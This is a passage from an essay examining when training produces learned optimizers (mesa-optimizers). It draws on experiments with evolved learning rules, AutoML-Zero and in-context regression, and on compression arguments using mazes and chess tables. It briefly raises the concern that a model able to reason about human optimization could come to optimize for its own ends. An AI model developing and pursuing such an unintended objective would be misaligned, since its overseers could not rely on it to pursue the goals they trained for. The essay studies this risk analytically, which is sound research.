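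The same crude count gives at most 13^64, or about 10^71, arrangements for chess and 3^361, or about 10^172, for Go. Many of these are illegal, but far too many remain to store, and nobody has found a short list of rules for playing either game perfectly. The raw counts greatly overstate the variety, though. In a random sample of chess games, Ruoss and colleagues found that only 14.7 per cent of the boards had appeared in the training data, mostly from the opening moves, yet their network also evaluated new boards quite accurately. In Hex, going from an 8-by-8 to a 9-by-9 board multiplies the possible arrangements by 3^17, or about 129 million, but Jones found that each one-row increase in board size multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by only about seven. The agents had a built-in search, so this isn't a clean measure of how much stored policies can share.

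One way to estimate the effective N for a real set of tasks is to compare the tuning that all the instances need together with the tuning that one needs alone. If n instances have s bits in common and each needs d bits of its own, then

effective N = (s + nd)/(s + d).

With 1,000 instances, s = 900 and d = 100, the result is about 101. It falls to about 2 if d is only 1, and rises to 1,000 if the instances share nothing. The programs used for this comparison must be unable to search, because otherwise the search would count as something the instances have in common, and chess would look almost as uniform as tic-tac-toe.

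Bits of tuning are hard to measure in a neural network, so it is easier to count training examples. Baxter (1995) proved in *Learning Internal Representations* that a learner studying n related tasks together needs a number of examples per task that scales as a + b/n, compared with a + b if it learns each task separately. The term b is the number of examples needed to find a representation that suits all the tasks, and a is the number needed to learn one task once the representation is known. The total for all n tasks is b + na, which has the same form as the estimate above. If a = 10 and b = 990, a hundred tasks need 1,990 examples, about twice as many as one task alone. These figures are invented and leave out constants, but Baxter argues that b is much larger than a in speech and character recognition.

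The tasks in Baxter's theory share something other than a search, such as the preprocessing stage in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011) that removes small rotations and changes of size from handwritten characters. This stage helps with every character, and the program doesn't have to compare alternatives as a planner does.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one instance. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their definition of N is vague here, since environments can be alike in their broad features and random in their details, or the other way round. A chess instance could be a game, a type of opening or a single position. The model is based on maximizing the worst result on any instance, but training usually rewards the average, so the frequency of each instance also matters. If one instance makes up 90 per cent of training, each bit of tuning for that instance alone yields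 0.9 bits on average. The effective N is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1, however many rare instances there are.

### Keeping tasks narrow

If task diversity favours search, developers could reduce this effect by training each system on a narrower range of tasks. Hubinger and colleagues mention a proposal to build many separate AI services that together do the work of a single general system.

However, a narrow subject doesn't guarantee a small N. A service that only plays chess is very narrow, but chess is one of the main examples of a task that rewards search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that tasks which involve predicting people carry a further risk, because a program that can reason about how humans optimize could reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself. A commenter tested this argument by replacing optimization with photosynthesis, and noted that being able to reason about photosynthesis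 doesn't make a system able to photosynthesize. The argument is stronger for tasks that imitate human judgement, such as deciding court cases, but one participant in the discussion called even that "pretty speculative".

Where restriction does lower N, the restricted services in this model need more bits in total to match a single general program. With the quadratic cost, 1,000 instances and 10,000 bits, a general program gets 100 bits per instance, all from search. If the instances and bits are divided equally among 100 services, each service has ten instances and 100 bits. Its best x is then 5, and the total per instance falls to 12.5 bits. To get back to 100 bits per instance, each service would need 975 bits, or 97,500 for all of them, which is nearly ten times the original total. Search would then supply only 5 of every 100 bits. In Baxter's terms, with the invented figures from before,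 learning a hundred tasks separately takes 100,000 examples instead of 1,990.

Separate services also do badly with requests that nobody foresaw. A general program that searches can start work on a new problem immediately, whereas a service with stored answers needs more training first. A person or program must also decide which service gets each request and how to combine the results. If a trained program does this, it must handle the full range of requests, which dividing the work was meant to avoid.

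## Experiments that vary the number of tasks

According to the bit-counting model, stored answers do best when there are few tasks, and a reusable procedure does best when there are many. The most direct test is to run the same search with different numbers of tasks and compare the programs it returns. In the experiments closest to this test, the reusable procedure is usually a learning procedure, which works out how to do a task from examples.

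The results of such an experiment need to be interpreted according to whether the researchers asked for a learning procedure. If they build a place for one into every candidate program, the search can only decide what goes there. A search that scores only the final answers will produce a learning procedure only when it improves the score. The argument about strong search is mainly about optimizers that nobody asked for, since hardly anyone doubts that a search for learning algorithms can find one.

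### Chalmers's evolved learning rules

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, ran an early experiment that varied the number of tasks. He used single-layer networks, in which two to seven input units connect directly to one output unit. Each task consists of input patterns with their correct outputs. In one of the easiest tasks, the output should be 1 whenever the fifth input is on. A network starts with random connection strengths and goes through the patterns ten times. After each pattern, an update rule changes every connection strength.

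Evolution works on the update rule. A genome of 35 bits specifies the numbers k₀ to k₁₀ in

Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

where w is the strength of the connection, a the activity of its input unit, o the network's output and t the correct output. The scale k₀ takes five bits. The other ten numbers take three bits each and can be 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4.

This space contains the delta rule, a standard learning method. Setting k₀ = 4, k₈ = −2, k₉ = 2 and the rest to zero gives Δw = 8a(t − o). The rule strengthens the connections from active inputs when the output is too low and weakens them when it is too high. Repeating these steps over many patterns reduces the error. The delta rule is therefore an optimizer in the same sense as gradient descent, although it follows a slope instead of comparing a list of candidates.

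Chalmers started each run with 40 random genomes and let them evolve for 1,000 generations. A rule's fitness was its average accuracy on 20 tasks, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Over ten runs, the best rules averaged 92.3 per cent. Two of the ten were versions of the delta rule, and two more were slight variations on it, such as 8(a − 0.5)(t − o). Chalmers estimates that the delta rule evolved in about a fifth of all runs. On ten further tasks not used during evolution, the ten best rules averaged 91.9 per cent.

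He then varied the number of tasks from 1 to 20. With a single task, the winning rules scored 89.7 per cent on that task but only 53 per cent on new ones, barely better than guessing. Scores on new tasks rose as he added tasks, and with about ten they nearly matched scores on the old ones. Scores on the old tasks stayed near 90 per cent throughout, so they could not be used to tell whether a rule was general.

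The result fits the model, but Chalmers's setup already required learning. The genome cannot store connection strengths, and every network starts from random ones, so even the best genome for a single task encodes an update rule, one that pushes any network towards the solution of that task. Chalmers compares this to a developmental process for an innate ability. He also admits that he chose an encoding that allowed the delta rule. About 23,000 of the 2^35 possible genomes (one in 1.5 million) encode some version of it. A run tests at most 40,000 genomes, so random sampling would find the delta rule in about 3 per cent of runs. Evolution found it considerably more often, but Chalmers had made the search space small.

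### What evolution wrote in AutoML-Zero

A better test would allow the search to find either programs that store a solution or programs that learn one. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) came closer to this by evolving whole programs, each with three functions. Setup runs once at the start. Predict receives the features of an example and produces a prediction. Learn runs after each prediction during training and receives the correct answer. All three share a small memory of single numbers, vectors and matrices. After training, the evaluation runs Predict alone on fresh examples and measures its error.

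The instructions are high-school-level mathematical operations, such as adding two vectors or taking the larger of two numbers, and include no derivatives or ready-made parts from machine learning. Evolution repeatedly picks a few programs at random, copies the best of them with a random change, and discards the oldest program in the population. Good programs are so rare in this space that random sampling works only on the simplest tasks.

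Each task in this experiment came from a "teacher", a two-layer network with fixed random weights. The teacher multiplies eight features by an 8-by-8 matrix, sets negative results to zero, and combines the rest into one answer. With one teacher, evolution produced a program with the teacher's formula and weights written into it. With up to 100 teachers, no single set of weights fits every task. In that case, evolution produced a program that starts from random weights and learns the right ones by backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each weight in a layered network contributes to the error.

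In the program, s stands for a single number, v for a vector and m for a matrix. The features of the current example are in v0 and the correct answer is in s0.

| Function | Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | m1 = random matrix, values very close to 0 | Creates the first-layer weights |
| Setup | s3 = 4.1 | Sets the learning rate, the size of the corrections |
| Setup | v4 = random vector, values around −0.033 | Creates the second-layer weights |
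| Predict | v6 = m1 · v0 | Applies the first-layer weights to the features |
| Predict | v7 = max(0, v6) | Sets negative values to zero |
| Predict | s1 = v7 · v4 | Combines the hidden units into a prediction |
| Learn | v3 = 1 where v6 is positive, otherwise 0 | Marks the hidden units that were active |
| Learn | s1 = s0 − s1 | Computes the error |
| Learn | s2 = s1 × s3 | Multiplies the error by the learning rate |
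| Learn | v2 = s2 × v3 | Computes the change to the second-layer weights |
| Learn | v3 = v2 × v4 | Carries the error back through the second layer |
| Learn | m0 = outer product of v3 and v0 | Computes the change to each first-layer weight |
| Learn | m1 = m1 + m0 | Updates the first-layer weights |
| Learn | v4 = v2 + v4 | Updates the second-layer weights |

For example, a network might have one feature, one hidden unit and a learning rate of 0.1. If the feature is 1, the first-layer weight is 2 and the second-layer weight is 1, the prediction is 2. If the correct answer is 3, the error is 1, and one round of Learn adds 0.1 to each weight. The next prediction is 2.1 × 1.1 = 2.31, so the error falls to 0.69. Exact gradient descent would have added 0.2 to the second-layer weight, because it also multiplies by the hidden unit's activity, which is 2. The evolved program uses only whether the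 unit was active, so it approximates backpropagation.

### How much the experimenters supplied

AutoML-Zero partly built learning into its setup. It provided a loop that alternates Predict with Learn, gave Learn the correct answers and included lasting memory, so evolution did not have to discover the idea of training. But a program could still score well without learning anything, and this happened when there was only one teacher. The result is therefore more informative than Chalmers's, where every candidate was a learning rule.

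The list of permitted operations did even more to determine the outcome. Real and colleagues allowed only operations that occur in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, and they fixed the length of each function. Predict had room for three instructions and could use three operations, and the finished Predict uses each of them once. Learn had room for nine instructions and could use eight operations, and the eight lines in the table use each of them once. Evolution still had the hard task of putting these operations in order and connecting them to the right memory addresses, but the operations themselves came from the known solution.

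Real and colleagues also provide only limited evidence for comparing few teachers with many, because they report a single experiment. They divided its 1,000 worker processes into groups that scored programs on 1, 5, 22 or 100 tasks. These groups also differed in population size. They don't say how many teachers it takes before learned weights replace stored ones, so their results don't provide a curve to compare with Chalmers's.

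A second set of experiments gave the search less help. Evolution started from empty programs and could use 58 operations in Predict and Learn, and the programs had to distinguish between pairs of image classes. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs that had not been used in the search. The best program classified 84.06 per cent of test images correctly, against 82.22 per cent for the hand-designed network. It computes a gradient and scales it to a fixed length before each update, so gradient descent can appear without a tailored list of operations. However, the search was still given a Learn function, and these runs did not test whether fewer tasks would have led to stored weights.

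They did test a different kind of variety, by having half of the workers score programs on handwritten digits instead of photographs. The share of runs that beat a plain neural network on photographs rose from 13 to 27 per cent. With digits alone, no run did. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, and the margins of error for the 13 and 27 per cent overlap. Mixed data may have helped evolution find good learning procedures, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would otherwise have found stored ones.

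Evolved learning procedures can also depend on accidents of the tasks that produced them. Some programs set their learning rate to the length of a vector, which happened to work well on the search tasks. On data with more features, the length changed and accuracy could drop sharply. Real and colleagues had to find these lines of code by hand and replace them with constants.

### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

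DeepMind has since applied the requested approach on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and an update rule changes the agent so that it receives more reward. People normally design this rule. Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* quotes an abstract that describes a system that discovers the rule from the experience of a population of agents in many environments.

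One version, Disco57, beat the best hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it also worked on benchmarks outside its training, including the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103, which came from a more diverse set of environments, was stronger. *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) concludes that automated methods that scale with data and compute may lead the design of such rules in future.

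This result agrees with Chalmers's finding that more varied tasks produce more general learning rules, and extends it to a rule that improves on human designs. But the two training sets differ in both the number and the kinds of environments, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributed. And because the system was built to return a learning rule, its success can't show that one would have arisen otherwise.

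### Regression problems and the task threshold

The closest experimental evidence on procedures that arise without being asked for comes from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A trained transformer can adapt to examples in its input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many training tasks are needed before in-context learning works on new tasks.

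Each task is a list w of eight hidden coefficients. The network reads up to 16 pairs of an input x and an answer y, where y is w · x plus noise, and predicts each y before seeing it. Raventós and colleagues fixed a set of M coefficient lists in advance and trained the network only on these, with fresh inputs and noise every time. Training scored only the predictions. This rewarded the network for using earlier pairs, which carry information about w, but the set-up did not supply a method for doing so or reward success on coefficients outside the set.

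They compared the network with two ideal methods. The stored-task estimator keeps all M coefficient lists and takes a weighted average of them, in which list i has a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors of list i on the pairs so far) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression stores no tasks. It computes an estimate from the pairs alone,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs, y the answers, and I is the identity matrix. The σ² term pulls the estimate towards zero while there are few pairs.

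Suppose each task has one coefficient, the stored coefficients are 1 and 3, σ² is 0.25, and a new task has a coefficient of 2.5. After one pair with x = 1 and y = 2.5, the stored-task estimator gives 98 per cent of the weight to 3 and estimates 2.96, while ridge regression estimates 2.5/1.25 = 2. After ten such pairs, the stored-task estimator has converged to 3, while ridge regression has reached 2.44 and gets closer to 2.5 with each further pair.

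With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the stored-task estimator, accurate on the training tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, and with 32,768 tasks it did as well as ridge regression on tasks it had never seen. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks because more data for each task moves the network towards the stored-task estimator below that range and towards ridge regression above it. A smaller network had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not shift the threshold.

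Above the threshold, the network doesn't seem to rely only on an imprecise memory of the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues blurred the stored-task estimator by spreading each stored list of coefficients over nearby values, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. At moderate numbers of tasks, the network still outperformed it. The threshold also rose only in proportion to the number of coefficients, from roughly 2^14 tasks with 8 coefficients to 2^16 with 32, although the number of stored tasks needed to cover all possibilities grows exponentially.

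This is good evidence that varied tasks can lead to a general procedure nobody specified. But it fits poorly with the premise about a strong base optimizer. For any finite M, the stored-task estimator has the lowest possible training loss, so a base optimizer that always found the best scorer would return it. Ridge regression appears because training falls short of that optimum, whether through limited capacity or some bias towards simpler solutions.

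It is also unclear whether the general procedure is an optimizer. Ridge regression can be done by solving linear equations, which Gauss–Jordan elimination does without comparing alternatives. The stored-task estimator is in one respect closer to a search, since it scores M candidates against the data. So the switch could be from a method that compares options to one that doesn't. We can't tell from the predictions alone, because a transformer could also approach the ridge answer through steps like those of gradient descent inside its layers.

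### Why the general rule can come first and then disappear

The switch can also reverse during training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed similar networks through training. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then left it for the stored-task solution. With 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there until training ended. This threshold is far below 16,384, although the tasks also had eight coefficients and 16 pairs. The network, noise and training differed, so a threshold measured in one set-up can't be assumed to hold in another just because the tasks are similar.

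The reversal makes sense if training trades loss against complexity. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, express this as the log-odds η that a network behaves like the stored-task solution:

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

N is the number of training steps and D is the number of tasks. ΔL is the stored-task solution's advantage in training loss. The last term is a penalty for that solution's greater complexity, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the network's behaviour. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network follows the general rule. The loss term grows with N and eventually exceeds the penalty. This takes longer with more tasks, because a longer list of tasks is more complex and gives a smaller advantage over the general rule.

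Setting η to zero gives the time of the reversal:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, doubling the penalty and halving the advantage in loss makes N* sixteen times as large. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed that N* grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Their formula also reproduced most of the variation in the networks' predictions, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression. They measured complexity more crudely, by compressing the code and data for each solution and taking the smallest file, and they acknowledge that this may not reflect how hard a solution is for a transformer to implement.

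Carroll and colleagues estimated complexity from the trained networks by measuring how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. By this measure, the complexity of the stored-task solution rose as tasks were added and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where reversals began. Above 32 tasks, the measured complexity unexpectedly levelled off, possibly because the networks had not stored all the tasks accurately.

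The bit-counting model contains a similar effect. In the earlier example with 100 instances, raising the budget from 10,000 to 100,000 bits lifts the total from 125 to 1,025 bits per instance, but search still contributes only 50, so nearly all of the new total comes from stored policies. More selection can therefore favour stored answers. In the model these add to the search, whereas in the regression networks they replace the general rule.

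Greater capacity also favours the stored-task solution. Wurgaft and colleagues found this effect in wider networks. In Raventós's experiments, making the small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, but making the larger one wider had no effect. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

Researchers disagree about whether the general rule can last. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, more training only brought the network closer to ridge regression. In a simpler setting, where the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn, Wurgaft and colleagues found that it drifted slowly towards the stored-task solution even with many tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the error on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100.

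Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive when a general rule gives way to learned topics in a model of documents, where each topic is a set of word frequencies. The general rule estimates the chance of a word as (its count so far + 1)/(words so far + vocabulary size). The amount of data needed to learn this rule doesn't depend on the number of topics. Learning the topics takes more training words than the number of topics times the vocabulary size. With 512 topics, 32 words in the vocabulary and 128 words per document, that threshold is 128 documents, and it doubles if the number of topics doubles. One-layer transformers followed both predictions. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general rule must give way as data grows, unless something limits the network's parameters or its training.

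They also object to others calling the later solution "memorising". It stores the topics but not the training documents, and it still has to infer the topic of each new document from its words. It therefore generalizes to new documents but not to new topics. A drop in performance on new tasks doesn't prove that a network has become a lookup table.

A limit on what the network can store may explain why the general rule sometimes lasts. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They found two thresholds in the number of chains, K. Below the lower threshold, the networks never reach the best general rule, because the circuit for stored chains forms first. Between the lower threshold and the upper one, K₂,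 the general rule appears but lasts only for a time that grows roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², so halving the distance to K₂ makes it last about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues suggest that above K₂ the general rule stays because the network can't reliably store and retrieve the chains.

They also traced the circuits behind each solution. For the general rule, one layer links each state to the one before it, and the next layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came after them. For the stored solution, the network computes a summary of which chain produced the input and uses it to retrieve that chain's probabilities. Neither circuit, as they describe it, generates candidates and selects the highest-scoring one. In these networks, adding tasks changed a stored solution into a general one without producing an optimizer.

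## When compression favours a search procedure

A search that prefers short programs may return a general procedure even when it scores candidates on very few tasks, because stored answers make a program longer. The lengths of the procedure and the stored answers, in bits, are easiest to compare for a program that receives one observation at each step and then chooses an action.

### The size of a stored policy

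A program that stores its whole policy as a table needs a row for every sequence of observations it might receive. If each observation is a single bit, there are 2^20 (about a million) sequences of 20 steps and 2^100 (about 10^30) sequences of 100 steps. With two possible actions, each row takes one bit, so the table for 20 steps fits into 128 kilobytes, but no computer could hold the table for 100 steps.

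A planner replaces the rows with three parts:

length of planner = search routine + model of the task + objective

None of the three has to grow with the number of steps. Looking 100 steps ahead takes the same code as looking 20 ahead, with a different number for the limit. This is why Hubinger and colleagues describe a learned optimizer as a highly compressed version of the policy it carries out.

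A planner can be far shorter than the full table and still not be the shortest program that performs the task. For example, a rule based only on the last three binary observations needs eight rows, whether it runs for 20 steps or 100.

### One long maze

Suppose the route through a single long maze passes L junctions, with two ways on at each. Writing down the route takes about L bits. A path-finder that reads any maze as input and explores it takes a fixed number of bits, say 2,000. Once the route passes more than about 2,000 junctions, the path-finder is shorter than the stored route. A base optimizer that looks for the shortest successful program will then return a program that solves every maze, even though it scored candidates on only one maze.

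The switch is sharp if each extra bit halves a program's weight, as in Solomonoff induction. At 1,990 junctions the stored route has about a thousand times the path-finder's weight, and at 2,010 the ratio is reversed. Any pattern in the route moves the switching point. If nine turns in ten go left, a good code needs only about 0.47 bits per turn, and the program that stores the route stays shorter than the path-finder up to about 4,260 junctions.

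The path-finder also needs access to the maze. If it must print the route without receiving the maze as input, it has to contain the maze as its model of the task. A 100-by-100 grid has 19,800 places where an inner wall could stand, so a plain list of the walls takes 19,800 bits. A route that never revisits a cell passes at most 10,000 junctions, so it takes at most 10,000 bits. Storing the route is then shorter, unless the maze has a short description.

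### Chess tables and chess programs

We can make the same comparison in chess with real files. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) considers two ways for a machine to play perfectly and finds both impractical. One is a "dictionary" with the correct move for each of roughly 10^43 positions. The other is to follow every line of play to its end, about 10^120 variations from the opening position.

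Programmers have since built the dictionary for endgames by working backwards from checkmate. The tables described in Lichess' *Op1* take 63 tebibytes and cover 1.3 per cent of all legal positions with eight pieces, kings included. The programmer behind the widely used Syzygy tables, posting as syzygy, estimates in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* that a complete eight-piece set would take 1.5 to 2 petabytes. There are about 3.8 × 10^16 such positions, so the set would be enormous even though it was compressed to less than half a bit per position.

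Programs that search can be very short. The smallest edition of the chess program LeanChess takes 288 bytes, according to its *Lean Introduction*. It examines every line of play to depth three and evaluates the resulting positions by counting material, but it leaves out castling, promotion and several other rules. Toledo Gutiérrez's *Toledo Atomchess Game* presents a 779-byte program that also looks three half-moves ahead and includes nearly all the rules.

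| Program or table | What it does | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Complete eight-piece tables (estimate) | Perfect play with up to eight pieces | 1.2 to 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Lichess's partial tables | Perfect play in 1.3 per cent of eight-piece positions | 5.5 × 10^14 |
| Atomchess Reloaded | Three-half-move search, nearly full rules | 6,232 |
| LeanChess | Depth-three search, reduced rules | 2,304 |

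These sizes depend on the machine. LeanChess became at least 18 bytes shorter when its programmer switched to a processor with an extra pair of instructions, but the gap between the programs and the tables is far too large for such a change to matter.

The small programs don't play nearly as well as the tables. To match them, a program would have to search to the end of the game. This takes little extra code, mainly for the missing promotions and the rules for draws, but far more time. Shannon estimated that a program checking one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though checking his 10^120 variations would take about 10^106 years. Judged by length alone, the program would still rate highly because it is short and plays well, even though it is too slow to use.

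The tables have a short description too, because a generator of ordinary size can produce them. They are large because they store the results of work that the generator would otherwise have to repeat. Generating one of the smaller eight-piece tables took syzygy 5 hours and 40 minutes, and syzygy expects the largest ones without pawns to take nearly two weeks each. There is a similar trade-off between size and speed among formats for storing the tables. In *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues found that the Syzygy format was the most compact of those they compared and the slowest to answer queries.

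A short search program can still be strong at practical speeds if it doesn't have to be perfect. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* covers a competition for chess engines of at most 4,096 bytes, in which the top two had ratings above 3000. The 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without a built-in search would take 540 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter, over 100,000 times the competition's size limit. Nobody tried to make that network small, and its rating comes from a different pool of opponents. But a chess program can clearly replace a lot of stored knowledge with a few kilobytes of search.

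### Short programs that don't search

The path-finder beat the stored route, but a wall-follower also solves any maze without loops. It turns left if possible, otherwise goes straight on, otherwise turns right, otherwise turns back. If this rule takes 100 bits, it is shorter than the stored route once the route passes more than 100 junctions, and it is always shorter than the 2,000-bit path-finder. When the route is that long, a preference for short programs still selects a general procedure from a single maze, but one that never compares alternatives. The path-finder wins only if the mazes have loops that trap the wall-follower, or if the score counts wasted steps.

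The wall-follower and the route-finder are similar. Suppose a program follows the left wall on a map in its memory, erases each detour into a dead end and prints the remaining route. This is depth-first search, a standard search method, which explores paths and drops the bad ones as the route-finder does. The program needs extra code to keep track of the route, so a search for the shortest program would return it instead of a plain wall-follower only if the score made up for the extra code.

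Games can have such shortcuts too. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon describes a rule that identifies every won position. The pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and the ones in each column are counted. If every count is even, the player to move is losing. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the rows are 011, 100 and 101, and only the middle column has an odd count. Taking two matches from the pile of 3 makes every count even and leaves the opponent in a losing position. The rule works for any number of piles of any size, although the number of possible lines of play soon becomes enormous.

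Part of chess has a shortcut too. In 1914, the engineer Torres y Quevedo built a machine that followed a fixed set of rules to force checkmate with king and rook against a lone king. Shannon thought there would probably never be a simple and exact formula for chess as a whole, because its rules are so arbitrary and complicated. A preference for short programs leads to search when a problem is short to state but has no short direct solution, unlike loop-free mazes and Nim, which are just as short to state but can be solved directly by a short program.

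### When knowledge takes up most of the bits

In mazes and board games, the planner's model is small because the rules are simple. A planner for a messier world might need a model of a billion bits, a search routine of 2,000 bits and an objective of 1,000 bits, so a short search routine is little evidence that the whole program is short.

If a rival program made of heuristics needs the same knowledge, the billion bits cancel out, and the planner is shorter when the heuristics take more than 3,000 bits. But heuristics can often work without most of that knowledge. A program that waters a greenhouse whenever the soil is dry needs one threshold, whereas a planner needs a model of how the plants respond to water. The planner is then shorter only if it saves more bits elsewhere than its model adds.

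The program could avoid much of this added length by learning the model as it runs. Hubinger and colleagues count this in favour of learned optimizers, because a program that can discover the important features of its environment needs less information about them in advance. However, Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that there is a limit to how far this can go for programs that predict sequences of bits.

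Say that a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg's theorem is that

if p learns every sequence of description length up to n, then K(p) > n − c

where K again stands for the length of the shortest description, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. The proof uses the same kind of sequence as Putnam's, one built so that the predictor gets every bit wrong. The description of that sequence is longer than the predictor's by at most a constant. If the predictor were much shorter than n bits, this sequence would therefore be one of those it was supposed to learn.

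To learn every sequence of description length up to a million bits, a predictor must therefore be about a million bits long. Legg also shows that slightly more than n bits are enough for sequences of description length up to n. The predictor in that proof stores the number of programs up to n bits long that never stop producing output. It runs all programs up to that length until that many have produced enough bits, then follows one that fits the data. The theorem shows that a learner this general can't be short, but it doesn't rule out search, since this predictor works by testing candidate programs. Legg extends the point to reinforcement learners, because they have to predict their rewards.

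The theorem relies on sequences that are almost impossible to compute. Legg shows that one small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps. Any sequence that matters in practice should meet this condition. But after seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps. This can take about four trillion steps after 20 bits and 5 × 10^30 after 50, which makes the predictor too slow to use. A fast predictor still fails on some sequence whose program is about as short and fast as the predictor itself. A learner that has to be both short and fast must therefore favour some patterns at the expense of others, and encoding which ones to expect makes it longer.

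Some data have no pattern to learn. Suppose a program has to reproduce m labels, each chosen by a coin flip. Fewer than 2^(m−k) programs are shorter than m − k bits, so fewer than one in 2^k of the possible lists of labels can be compressed by more than k bits. For a million labels, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The shortest program is therefore almost certainly not much shorter than a table of the labels, and adding a search routine would only make it longer.

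### Whether neural networks feel this pressure

Training a network doesn't measure program length. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, without a bottleneck like the genome, so any preference for short programs has to come from elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues say it can come from explicit measures, such as a penalty on large weights, or from the network's architecture, which tends to favour simple functions. But either might favour something other than short code.

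With a loop, a route-finding program that repeats one pass 5,000 times is hardly longer than one that repeats it five times. An ordinary feed-forward network uses each weight only once per run, so it needs separate weights for each pass. Suppose one pass extends the explored paths by one cell and takes 500 bits of weights. A route with 5,000 junctions then needs at least 5,000 passes, or 2.5 million bits, while storing the route takes only 5,000 bits. A longer maze doesn't help, because both figures grow in proportion. The argument from a single maze therefore fails for this network, and the tasks must again be varied for compression to favour search. The same 2.5 million bits of weights could solve other mazes of that size, so they take less space than stored routes once there are more than 500 mazes.

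Recurrent networks, and language models that write out intermediate steps, reuse the same weights on each pass, so they don't need a separate copy for each step. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position of its input within a single pass, but it does so in parallel, which doesn't help with steps that depend on each other.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes the connection exact for one kind of looped network. The network repeats a single transformer block, has as much memory as it needs, and stores its weights at a fixed precision. For a function whose shortest program takes K bits, the smallest total weight that can compute it is approximately

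K / log₂ K

in units where the smallest non-zero weight counts as 1. The approximation becomes exact, in ratio, as K grows. We divide by the logarithm because the position of a non-zero weight also carries information: choosing one of 1,000 positions conveys about ten bits. A function that takes a million bits of code would need about 50,000 units of weight. The proof works in both directions. A program can list the non-zero weights and simulate the network, and a network can encode any program in the pattern of its non-zero weights. In these networks, a penalty on large weights is ultimately a penalty on long programs, so the arithmetic of the single maze applies.

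The same penalty has a different effect on a feed-forward network. Musat cites a 2025 theorem by Jacot that relates the smallest weight norm of a residual network (a common feed-forward design) to the size of the smallest circuit that computes roughly the same function. A circuit needs separate parts for every operation, so repeating a pass ten times takes about ten times as many parts. The penalty therefore favours functions that need little computation, which disfavours a search through many candidates.

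Even in the looped case, the result holds only for the network that exactly minimizes the training objective, and it doesn't show that gradient descent finds that network. Musat's preliminary work also suggests that drawing network weights at random from the usual distributions does not give functions the same probabilities as Solomonoff induction.

Experiments do show a preference for simple functions. Sterkenburg discusses one in which researchers drew random weights for a fully connected network and recorded which function from bits to bits it computed. A function's probability roughly followed 2^(−C), where C is a complexity score based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a method that shortens data by referring back to repeated stretches. Sterkenburg doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat this preference as a stand-in for the universal preference. The difference matters for search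 because a short route-finder may produce a list of answers with very few repeats, which would have a high Lempel–Ziv score. A network with this bias could therefore be more likely to compute a repetitive rule than to run a short search.

There is also evidence that training itself favours compression. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Musat notes that it can lead a network that has already memorized its training data to generalize later without new data, an effect known as grokking. The effect is clearest in carefully chosen small tasks, and it isn't obvious how strong the pressure towards compression is elsewhere.

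*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys explanations of why large networks generalize when they have enough capacity to fit their data in many ways. All the explanations rely on a preference for simpler models among those that fit. Classical learning theory can prove that restricting the class of models helps generalization, but the survey finds no corresponding proof for the simplicity of an individual model. Musat does derive generalization bounds based on a model's simplicity, measured by its weight norm, but only for the looped networks in the theorem. The kind of simplicity that networks prefer may also suit some data better than others. The survey cites work that traces the preference to a common activation function and finds it nearly ideal for classifying images but inadequate for tabular data.

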